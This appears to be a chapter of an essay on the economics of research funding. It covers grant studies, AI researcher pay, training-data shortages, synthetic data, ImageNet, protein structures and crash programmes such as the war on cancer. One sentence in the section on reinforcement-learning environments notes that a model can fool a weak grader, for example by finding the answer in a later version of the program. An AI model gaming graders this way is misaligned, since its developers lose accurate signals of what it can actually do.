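If the NIH grants did so little for individual scientists because the scientists had other sources of money, grants should do more for recipients who have none. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) tested this on small American energy companies that applied for Department of Energy research grants. The department awards these grants through competitions on topics such as solar-powered desalination. Officials rank the applicants before they know how many grants there will be, so a firm that just missed a grant is a fair comparison for one that just won. An average competition had 11 applicants and fewer than two winners.

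The early-stage grant was small, at most $150,000 in 2013, and was meant to fund nine months of proof-of-concept work. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early version of the study, found that the grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The effects were larger for firms that had more trouble raising money. Howell thinks firms benefited because they could build and test prototypes, and that it is unlikely investors simply treated the grant as a mark of quality.

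Howell (2019) reports in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* that the same grant raised a firm's patent count, weighted by how often later patents cite each one, by about 250%. Young firms and firms with few or no patents gained most. Each grant a firm had already won reduced the effect by 20%.

Firms that had won the first grant could apply for a second of up to $1 million. The second grant doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents but had no measurable effect on its staff, revenue or wages. By Howell's averages, the smaller first grant produced about ten times as many citation-weighted patents per dollar. The estimates for the second grant are less reliable, because each competition had too few applicants for Howell to look only at firms near the cutoff for winning. But they probably overstate the grant's effect, since the winners were presumably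 better firms to begin with. In an overview for NBER, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell writes that almost 40% of the firms with a first grant never applied for the second, and that those that did apply seem to have been the weaker firms. Many of the better firms probably had other ways to pay for their research by then.

In Howell's data, firms that won the first grant had 19% more employees and a 29% larger payroll than they would otherwise have had. About two thirds of the payroll growth therefore went to more employees and one third to higher pay.

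Howell and Brown (2019), in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, matched the firms to their employees' tax records and found that the pay rises had a different cause from those in Goolsbee's study, though they look similar on a small scale. People who had joined before the firm applied for a grant earned 16% more after it won, and those with the longest service gained most. New hires earned no more than they would have at a firm that lost. If the firms had been bidding for scarce engineers, the new hires should have benefited too. Howell and Brown think that the early employees had accepted low pay while the firm was short of cash, in return for more later. Of the 97 grant winners who replied to their email survey, 56% said they had made such arrangements.

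Spending a grant on pay doesn't by itself show that staff were scarce. Staff at these firms had in effect been lending their employers money for research, and the grants let the employers repay them.

### The price of a new topic

Scientists who already have good jobs may be hard to move to new topics, even with a lot of money. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, looked at which scientists applied. The size of the fund made some difference, but the topic's similarity to the scientist's existing work mattered most. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

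*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) uses these decisions to estimate how much grant money makes a change of topic worthwhile. For a 30% change in their research, which is common, scientists would expect about $4 million, more than the NIH gives under any of its usual grants. The scientists who won grants moved towards the new topic and published more, but both effects faded after four to five years.

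Targeted funding can be worthwhile despite high switching costs. The published study found that more productive scientists tend to apply for these grants, which may more than make up for the extra expense. But Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier draft in which the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research came out about equal, so the favourable conclusion is not very secure. The high switching costs also apply to established scientists, who have laboratory equipment and a reputation in their old subject, while doctoral students have much less to give up.

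### What comparisons between winners and losers miss

All these grant studies compare people or areas that got money with others that didn't in the same years. If government spending raises every biologist's pay nationwide, grant winners and losers both have to pay more, so the comparison doesn't show the increase. Some of the patents that Azoulay and colleagues found may also come from scientists who would otherwise have worked in an area without a windfall. So a funder can't predict the effect of a huge programme by multiplying the effect of one grant by ten thousand.

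Funders also know little about who would make the best use of more money. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) notes growing evidence that average returns are good, but says nobody has had reliable estimates of how returns differ between researchers, partly because no one has found a good unit for measuring knowledge.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens avoided the problem of shared wages in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023) by studying the whole American economy. They identified large postwar changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies that had little to do with the state of the economy. When the agencies got more money for research outside defence, business productivity rose, though it took most of a decade. They estimated the return at well over 100% and credited government-funded research with between a fifth and a quarter of business productivity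 growth since the Second World War. They found no such gain from defence research.

If the money had only made scientists richer, productivity wouldn't have risen. Goolsbee's findings are compatible with those of Fieldhouse and Mertens, because pay can respond within a year or two, while the supply of scientists and the use of their discoveries take much longer to grow. Goolsbee found the biggest pay rises in defence, which may help explain why defence research did little for civilian productivity, but secrecy and military aims could also explain it. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate also covers decades in which American universities grew enormously and attracted students from around the world. An equally large budget increase would probably achieve less in a country that trains few scientists and admits few from abroad.

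### Paying for AI researchers

In the summer of 2025, AI companies began offering a few researchers as much as professional athletes earn. Sam Altman said that Meta had tried to hire OpenAI staff with signing bonuses of $100 million. According to The New York Times, Meta offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme to found a company, after he turned down half as much. Ordinary staff at frontier laboratories also became expensive. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's employees received shares worth an average of $1.5 million in 2025.

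The biggest offers mostly moved people between firms. Nearly all of the first eleven recruits Meta announced for its new laboratory came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. At least two people who joined the laboratory were back at OpenAI within weeks. The moves continued in January 2026, when Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI and helped to found the company Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI.

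Such an offer can still make sense for a single company. If a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research compute and a researcher's decisions make it 1% more productive, that researcher is worth $100 million a year to the company. But the whole field gains only if the researcher achieves more in the new job than in the old one. That may happen when a gifted person moves to a laboratory with more chips, for example, but a project that loses its leader slows down. *Defensive Hiring* is named after another possibility, that large firms hire researchers partly to keep them away from competitors. Outsiders can't tell how many of the offers in 2025 had that purpose.

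Pay is also a smaller part of the cost of research in AI than in most sciences. Romer could mostly ignore equipment because it made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending, but AI laboratories spend heavily on compute. Suppose the laboratories spend 70% of their research budgets on compute and 30% on staff. If a bidding war doubles everyone's pay and attracts nobody new, their costs rise by 30% and they get no more research. If they instead spend the same extra money on chips and the price stays the same, they get 43% more compute, which with σ = 1 raises research effort by about 28%. In a chip shortage, the price would rise and the gain would be smaller.

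Frontier laboratories provide much of this compensation in shares, so higher pay comes partly at the expense of their owners and leaves more cash for chips than the totals suggest. Universities and charities can't issue shares, so they have to match the salaries in cash or lose people, as the computer manufacturers in Goolsbee's study had to when the government was hiring. Private money is now making public research more expensive, the reverse of what happened then.

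Over several years, high pay probably enlarges the field, and faster than it would in medicine or aerospace. AI researchers' pay is widely reported, whereas students in Romer's day couldn't find out what scientists earned. Many physicists, mathematicians and programmers can also learn the work in months, and Deitke's career shows that a finished doctorate isn't necessary. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in late 2023 to about 4,000 two years later. Those figures include sales and office staff, and some of the newcomers came from rivals, but hiring a few top researchers from other companies can't explain fivefold growth.

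AI research is much shorter of experience than of people. Learning to run a very large training run requires working at one of the few companies that do them, so the number of people who can learn depends on how many beginners those companies take on. They have a reason to take on too few, because a company that spends two years training someone may then lose that person to a competitor that pays more. Money for apprenticeships, and for enough compute to give apprentices serious work, would therefore add more to the field than another bid for an already famous researcher, although the company that pays for it may get little of the benefit.

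Immigration rules also matter, since foreigners provided most of the growth in Romer's figures. In September 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee is trivial next to a $250 million pay offer, but for a university or a small company it can cost as much as a year's salary. So it mainly keeps out people at the start of their careers, the ones a growing field needs.

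### Newcomers on a late project

Even when a laboratory can hire enough people, they may not help soon enough. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Programmers call this Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn how the project works, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. A larger team also needs more coordination, because the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other rises from 45 in a team of ten to 105 in a team of fifteen.

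Suppose ten engineers are six months from finishing a project, so they have 60 person-months of work left. The laboratory adds five newcomers, who contribute nothing for three months while each takes up half of an experienced engineer's time. In those three months the team does 22.5 person-months of work instead of 30. All fifteen then finish the remaining 37.5 person-months in two and a half months, so raising the staff by half brings the project forward by two weeks. If the project had been three months from the end, the same newcomers would have delayed it by two weeks. In this example, hiring helps only if the original team has more than four and a half months of work left, and extra coordination would raise that threshold.

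Brooks called his law a great oversimplification. It applies best when everyone's work depends on everyone else's and the deadline is close, as in the last weeks before a large training run. A laboratory can add people with much less disruption by starting a separate line of research with a separate team. Using AI agents avoids much of the teaching, since a laboratory can give the same written instructions to a thousand copies at once, but people still have to review their work.

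## Can money create missing data?

A laboratory with enough chips and staff can still run short of training data. It can buy more within weeks if the data already exist and someone is willing to sell them. If the data have to come from slow measurements of the physical world, collecting them can take decades, even with funding.

### How much text is left

AI companies' demand for text is growing much faster than the supply. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the compute that companies use for pretraining quadruples each year.

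The best-known estimate of how long the text will last comes from *Will we run out of data?*, a study for Epoch AI (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). It starts from the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index, which hold about 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. (A token is about 0.8 of an English word.) Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough for training, but training on the good part several times can help as much as having three to five times as much new text. For example, if a fifth of the text is good and repetition triples its value, the 510 trillion tokens are equivalent to 306 trillion good tokens used once. The 2024 revision puts the total, adjusted for quality and repetition, at about 300 trillion.

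The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and a year later Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, some of them synthetic (written by an AI model). At that pace, a single training run would need 300 trillion tokens by late 2027. Villalobos and colleagues give 2028 as their median date for a shortage, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. It would come about a year earlier if companies train smaller models on extra text, which many do because small models are cheaper to run.

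The first version of the forecast had good text running out by 2026. Fortune (2024) attributes the move to a later date partly to researchers learning to use their data better, for instance by training on the same text several times.

Further improvements of this kind may postpone the shortage again, but probably not for long. Kim and colleagues trained small models on only 200 million tokens and asked how good the models could get with unlimited compute. They penalised memorisation far more heavily than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. If it does, it would postpone the shortage by less than two years, because demand for data grows 2.4-fold a year.

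Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that hiding random words from the model during part of its training also helps. The gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data, which would cover less than four months of growth in demand. They also found that a shortage of text harms larger models more. Both methods use extra compute to save data, so a laboratory can partly relieve a data shortage by buying chips.

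Economists disagree about whether data will limit AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers that predict it will. They also cite one that doesn't, because most improvements in training methods have also let models learn more from the same data. They say AI might become superhuman at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while a lack of data holds it back in other practical work.

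Since Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast, laboratories have also put far more effort into reinforcement learning, which needs tasks rather than text. The web contains few tasks with a reliable way to grade the answer, so laboratories have to make or buy them.

### Buying text that exists

Laboratories can buy existing text quickly. In 2024 Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, according to Reuters, and The Wall Street Journal valued OpenAI's deal with the newspaper publisher News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. But AI companies had long collected much of this text from the open web for free, so they were mainly buying permission and a steady supply of new posts and articles, rather than a large amount of additional text.

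The price of using books as training data depends heavily on the law. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle the lawsuit over nearly 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 each. If a book has 125,000 tokens, those books contain about 60 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of what Meta used for Llama 3. At the settlement price, Llama 3's training text would have cost $360 billion. A second-hand copy of a book, however, costs a few dollars, and Anthropic had legally bought and scanned millions of books before the ruling.

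The largest unused stock of text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, several times the usable stock on the web. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. Competing companies own the text, so no single buyer could get all of it.

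### Paying people to make it

Paying people to write ordinary text in bulk is prohibitively expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year. The typists' wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Laboratories instead pay for small amounts of data that the web lacks. They hire lawyers, doctors and programmers to write difficult problems, grade a model's answers and explain what a good answer needs.

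This has become a large business. Scale AI, for years one of the biggest suppliers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Meta has since absorbed most of the company. A competitor, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. If they earn $100 an hour on average, that would have paid for about four million hours of work, or roughly 4,000 people working full time for those six months. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

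Suppliers also sell practice environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might consist of a copy of a spreadsheet program, tasks such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that scores the results. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and suppliers about this market. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of the office messaging program Slack about $300,000. In 2025 Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is about a quarter of what the company spent on training compute in 2025, which was $4.1 billion by Epoch AI's figures.

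Training tasks and compute are complements. Mechanize, which builds training environments, estimates that a laboratory uses about $2,400 of compute to train on each task. A million tasks at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion, and training on them would take another $2.4 billion of compute.

Cheap tasks can therefore cost more per usable task than expensive ones. Suppose half of the tasks that cost $500 are usable, and 90% of those that cost $1,500. The laboratory often discovers that a task is bad only after training on it, which adds the cost of compute. With compute included, each usable task costs $5,800 if the laboratory buys the cheap ones and about $4,300 if it buys the expensive ones. A common fault is a grader that the model can fool, for example by finding the answer in a later version of the same program. Making a grader hard to fool takes many rounds of testing.

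The suppliers told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find. It is much harder to manage them, keep them from letting an AI do the work, and check what they deliver. One founder said his company could earn more if it could make more tasks at the required quality. With more money, a supplier can hire thousands of new contractors in a few weeks, but training people to check their work probably takes months.

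Tasks also lose their value as models improve. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves, and a laboratory may discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. The laboratory therefore has to keep paying for harder tasks, whereas a library of text keeps most of its value for years.

### Letting computers make it

When a computer can check answers, it can also produce training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, using the rules of each game to determine the winner. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs, and solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same approach works for much of programming, because a computer can run and test the code. In these subjects, labs can use more compute to produce the data they lack, so funding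 relieves the shortage as fast as they can get more chips.

Ordinary prose has no such check, and for years many researchers feared that models would get worse by training on their own output. If each model trains on the previous one's output, rare facts and unusual phrases disappear and the text becomes more uniform. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that this typically happens within a few generations when there isn't enough fresh human data, and is inevitable when there is none. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the most pessimistic result, a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, however much data it gets. But the proof is about a statistical model much simpler than a language model.

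Researchers still disagree about whether keeping all the human data in the training data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that some find errors then level off, while others argue that this only delays the collapse.

Developers still use a great deal of synthetic text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for a family of models, the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens. An AI model produced most of the synthetic web text by rephrasing existing documents, so each of those pages was based on something a person wrote. The synthetic text in the collapse experiments mostly wasn't based on human documents in this way.

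Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of rephrasing in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained a model on only 5 billion tokens of web text, then had it rewrite that text as tutorials, tables, questions and answers, and explanations of mathematics. They trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model predicted unseen text better than any model trained only on the originals, however many times they were repeated. Without rewrites, models got worse after about three passes through the originals. The best mixture contained more rewrites as compute increased, rising from 13% to 71% for the largest model. A stronger model's knowledge probably doesn't explain the gain, because the rewriting model was given only 1,000 documents rewritten by one.

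For question answering, repeating the original text in training worked better than rewriting it until the compute budget was large. Rewriting also helped less when the original text was of higher quality. Roberts and colleagues tested only one round of rewriting, so their results don't show what happens after many. When the rewriting model and the model being trained are the same size, rewriting a token takes about two thirds as much compute as training on it.

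Rewriting therefore looks like a good way to get more out of existing text. It can't supply facts that nobody has recorded.

### ImageNet

Computer vision researchers once faced a shortage of labelled pictures that money could have solved quickly, but nobody yet knew how to spend it. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton University, set out to collect pictures of nearly everything English has a noun for. Most researchers were working on better algorithms and used small sets of pictures. Reviewers turned down Li's applications for federal grants, according to Gershgorn's *The data that transformed AI research* (2017). Li first considered paying students $10 an hour to find and label the pictures, but at their pace the work would have taken 90 years.

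A student then told Li about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers small sums for short tasks. Li's team downloaded candidate pictures from the web and asked several workers whether each one showed, say, a Burmese cat. The software collected more votes when the question was hard. After two and a half years the team published 3.2 million labelled pictures as ImageNet, which later grew to about 15 million in 22,000 categories. Nearly 50,000 people in 167 countries worked on it. ImageNet supplied the training pictures for AlexNet in 2012.

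Labelling speeds up almost in proportion to the number of people doing it, because nobody has to wait for anyone else's answer. But Li's team could buy labels so quickly only because millions of people had already put photographs online. Even a generous grant in 1990 couldn't have paid for ImageNet, because there was no web to take the pictures from.

### Fifty years of protein structures

The data used to train AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took far longer to produce. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. To find the shape, scientists usually have to purify the protein, grow it into a crystal, and study how the crystal scatters X-rays. This can take months or years for one protein, and some proteins never form a usable crystal.

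In 1971 crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, with seven structures. It had fewer than 14,000 at the end of 2000 and about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold two decades later. Biologists often put the cost of determining one structure at about $100,000. At that price, the 170,000 structures cost around $17 billion, most of it public money. Running the archive cost far less, with its American branch spending several million dollars a year.

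DeepMind took only about four years, from 2016 to 2020, to turn these data into a program that could predict many structures almost as accurately as an experiment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical error of about one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly a third of the next best program's. The final training took a few weeks on hardware that DeepMind described as equivalent to 100 to 200 GPUs. AlphaFold also became more accurate by learning from its own confident predictions for about 350,000 other proteins. These synthetic data were useful because the program had first learned from real structures.

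More money could have led to AlphaFold sooner, but probably not decades sooner. Laboratories can study thousands of proteins at once, and in 2000 the US government began a large programme to do this. But more than nine tenths of the archive dates from after 2000, and much of that depended on brighter X-ray sources, better ways to produce proteins, and electron microscopes that don't need crystals. A funder in 1975 could have paid for more crystallographers, but some of the machines used later hadn't been invented. AlphaFold's design also relied on ideas about neural networks from the 2010s.

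The long wait was less of a loss than it seems, because almost none of the money was meant for AI. Biologists determined structures to learn how an enzyme worked or how a drug stuck to a virus, and they got their answers within a few years. They shared the results partly because journals and funders came to require it during the 1990s. Without that rule, DeepMind would have had to find and negotiate with thousands of laboratories.

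### Who may use the data

Any number of laboratories can learn from the same data, whereas a chip can run only one laboratory's experiment at a time. Sharing a collection of data can therefore help a whole field for little extra money. Two studies in biology measured how much sharing helped.

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied the American Type Culture Collection, which stores living cells, checks that they are labelled correctly, and sends samples to anyone who pays a modest fee. Scientists tend to deposit their most important cells there, so comparing those cells with others would exaggerate the collection's effect on research. To avoid this, Furman and Stern studied whole sets of cells that moved there for unrelated reasons, such as a scientist changing jobs. After the move, other researchers cited the articles that had first described these cells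 over 50% more often than they would have otherwise. The move did not change the cells, so better access and more reliable labels probably explain the increase. By a rough calculation, money spent on the collection produced more follow-up research than the same money spent on ordinary grants, though citations are an imperfect measure of progress.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the opposite case, in which access got harder. Around 2000, the company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to read human DNA. Celera let academics look at its gene sequences but charged companies for using them and forbade anyone to pass them on. These restrictions lasted at most two years for any gene, until the public project had read it too. Williams found that Celera's genes led to 20% to 30% less research and fewer medical tests than if they had always been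 free, and that the gap persisted after the restrictions ended.

Competition from Celera may have sped up the public project, so the study doesn't show that the world would have been better off without the company. Not all property rights discourage later research, either. Sampat and Williams (2019) found that patents on human genes hardly changed how much research others later did on those genes. Patent holders must at least publish what their patents cover, while Celera's contracts restricted the data themselves.

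AI companies mostly keep their purchased data private. Barber and Denain heard that a supplier charges four to five times as much for a task that only one laboratory may use. Suppose four laboratories each want a $1,000 task to teach the same skill. If they all buy the same non-exclusive task, they pay $4,000 altogether, but if each buys its own exclusive version, they pay about $18,000. The extra spending may give one of them a short advantage, but it adds almost nothing to the field's knowledge. A funder who cares about the whole field would do better to buy such tasks and publish them, although published answers can end up in training text and make the tasks useless as tests.

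### Data that take time

Money can also speed up physical measurements that can be made at the same time. UK Biobank, a British health study, recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health ever since. If 500 of them develop a rare disease each year, a researcher who needs 5,000 cases has to wait ten years. With twice as many volunteers, the wait falls to five. But measuring how a habit affects people's health after twenty years takes at least twenty years, however much money is spent.

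A company that needs more programming tasks can start paying for them when the shortage appears and expect results within months. A funder of slow measurements has to start long before anyone knows which data an AI model will need, and a wrong guess can waste decades. The safest choice is to require scientists to share their measurements and to fund ones that are useful even without AI, such as the protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, which would have been worth their cost even if AlphaFold had failed.

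## Can money produce a missing idea?

When researchers lack an idea, nobody can say exactly what the money should buy, whereas a funder who pays for slow measurements knows what to measure. Governments have still tried to force discoveries with crash programmes, which are large, hurried efforts towards a single goal. Whether these worked depended largely on what scientists already knew when the money came.

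### Five crash programmes

| Programme | Spending (dollars of the time) | What was missing at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from 1942 | about $2 billion | A way to make enough bomb material, and a working design | Two kinds of atomic bomb in about three years |
| Apollo, from 1961 | about $25 billion | Rockets and spacecraft on a new scale | A Moon landing in eight years |
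| National Cancer Act, from 1971 | $3.8 billion by 1977 | An explanation of what makes a cell cancerous | No general cure, but the discovery of cancer genes within ten years |
| Fusion energy, from the 1950s | tens of billions, in many countries | A way to keep extremely hot fuel under control | More energy out of the fuel than went into it in 2022, but no power plant |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | about $18 billion | Proof that any vaccine would work against COVID-19 | Two authorised vaccines in seven months |

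The Manhattan Project started with most of the physics it needed. Physicists had discovered at the end of 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split, and by 1942 they could calculate roughly how much material a bomb would take. They didn't know how to produce that much. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that works in a bomb, and the rest is chemically almost identical. But they had several plausible ways to separate the two or to make plutonium instead, and the US government could afford to try them all. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reports that the government first backed five methods, each with an expected cost of about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Experts changed their ranking of the methods several times, so choosing one at the start would have been risky.

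The project also needed a new idea. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from their reactors would go off too early in the planned design, in which a gun fires one piece of metal into another. They had to learn to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives instead, which took about a year. They knew exactly what they needed and could test the explosives on ordinary metals.

Apollo needed an enormous amount of engineering but little new science. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, the cancer centre's president, Craig Thompson, points out that NASA already knew all the physics it needed when it planned the flights.

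Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, also came after the main discoveries. Researchers already knew from earlier work on related viruses which protein a vaccine should target and how to hold it in the right shape. The government supported six vaccines of three different types and paid for doses before trials had shown which ones worked. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, ready for testing in about two years. Four decades and many billions of dollars later, there is still no approved HIV vaccine, because the virus changes quickly and hides in human cells, and nobody has found out how to make the immune system stop it.

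Fusion is harder to classify. The National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory in California, was meant to get more energy out of its fuel than the lasers put in by 2012, but took until 2022. Even then, powering the lasers took nearly a hundred times as much energy as the fuel released. Supporters of fusion blame a shortage of money. In 1976 American planners estimated that the largest budget they considered could produce a demonstration reactor by 1990, while the smallest would never produce one. Congress later provided less than the smallest. Nobody can know whether the largest budget would have worked, and the estimates came from people who wanted the money. Fusion also has to compete with cheap coal and gas, whereas the bomb and the Moon landing had a customer who would pay almost anything. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program,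 and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* notes that people generally consider the energy research of the 1970s less successful than those two projects.

It is easier to say afterwards that the science was ready. In 1939 the leading physicist Niels Bohr thought that nobody could make enough material for an atomic bomb without turning the whole United States into a factory. The 1971 debate about cancer is especially informative because scientists gave their warnings before anyone knew the outcome.

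### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer, and compared the task to splitting the atom and landing on the Moon. The budget of the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, rose from $233 million in 1971 to $815 million in 1977 (Rettig, 1977, *Cancer Crusade*).

A senator asked Robert Marston, the director of the NIH, whether ten years of spending on the scale of the Moon programme would have conquered cancer. Marston said no, because "we would have put the money in the wrong areas". Another senator, Peter Dominick, said that the necessary breakthroughs had not happened yet and "cannot be forced". *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer* (Cook, 2010) quotes two more warnings. The cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to trying to land on the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity".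 James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, expected "a massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity".

Supporters had scientific arguments too. James Holland, president of the American Association for Cancer Research, told the senators that viruses caused cancer in chickens, mice, cats, monkeys and other animals, and that proof for some human cancers would probably come soon. Doctors also had 32 drugs with some effect against cancer. Most critics agreed that cancer research deserved more money. They mainly objected to a separate agency modelled on NASA. Some worked for medical schools that depended on NIH grants. Congress left the cancer institute inside the NIH but gave it unusual independence.

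The critics were right about the first decade. The institute spent heavily on contracts to find human cancer viruses, hoping to make vaccines. In 1974 a review committee led by the biologist Norman Zinder concluded that scientists knew too little about how cancer starts for the comparison with polio vaccines to make sense. It was also sure that the programme would have achieved much more if it had let more laboratories compete for the money. Meanwhile, according to *The familiar dialectic between overclaiming and moral outrage over brain biology*, doctors ran a torrent of premature trials in which high doses of toxic drugs caused severe side effects and many deaths but brought little lasting benefit. Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016) recalls that critics were calling the law a failure ten years after it passed.

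But research on viruses had already led to an idea that the planners hadn't expected. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer gene in a chicken virus was an altered copy of a gene in healthy chicken cells. Cancer could therefore start in a cell's own genes, without a virus. This helped researchers design drugs, such as imatinib, against particular faulty genes. American regulators approved imatinib in 2001 for a form of leukaemia, and *Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* counts it among the successes that followed the Act.

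The benefit to patients took about thirty years to appear. *The role of aging in cancer* reports that the death rate from cancer fell 27% between 1971 and 2019, and says this is not an unqualified success. The steep part of the decline began around 2001. Research accounts for only part of the decline, because many people had also stopped smoking.

Money could eventually produce ideas about cancer because biologists could already remove and study tumours and knew something about how cells divide. Much of the new money also paid for training and basic research. The Cancer Letter's *Cancer reflects on progress* credits the Act with increasing support for projects that scientists had proposed themselves. This left them free to follow a surprise like the one in 1976, whereas a programme with a fixed plan would have kept looking for vaccines.

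### Several approaches at once

Suppose four groups each try a different approach to the same problem, and each approach independently has a 30% chance of working. The chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. The first approach adds 30 percentage points to that chance, the second 21, the third about 15 and the fourth about 10.

If each approach costs $100 million and takes two years, a funder can try all four at once for $400 million and know the results in two years. Trying them one at a time and stopping at the first success costs $253 million on average and has the same 76% chance of finding one that works, but it can take up to eight years.

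But the approaches may not be independent. Suppose all four depend on the same theory, which has a 40% chance of being right, and that each approach has a 75% chance of working if it is. Each approach still has a 30% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is just under 40%, and a hundred more approaches based on the same theory would add almost nothing. The methods for making bomb material also depended on shared physics, but that physics was well established. The plans for cancer vaccines all depended on the idea that viruses cause most human cancers, which turned out to be wrong. When every approach depends on the same unproven theory, a funder should pay for a test of the theory, or for people who don't believe it.

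In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson worked out when parallel approaches pay, using the example of an air force that wants a new fighter plane. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that it reveals a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. Scherer added the last strategy in this table, which Nelson had overlooked:

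| Strategy | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes at once is both faster and cheaper than building one, because a second chance at a good design often saves $50 million later. Building them one after another is cheapest but slowest. If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, building three at once is best.

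Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, described when an air force should fund several approaches in parallel. The case for doing so is clearest when the air force wants a large advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. AI laboratories meet these conditions when small trials reliably predict full-scale results.

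### The price of hurry

In a 1962 book, Scherer and Merton Peck described two other ways for research managers to save time. A manager can add staff, though each newcomer contributes less than the last, or start a new step before the previous one has produced all its results, at the risk of having to redo the new step.

In 1966 Scherer built a mathematical model of how much speed costs. In one example, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, which takes about 60 projects. The cheapest way to spread them over six periods is to run 6 in the first, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping once one succeeds. On average this funder pays for about 23 projects and waits about three periods. A funder who can't wait has to pay for all 60 at once, which costs 2.6 times as much.

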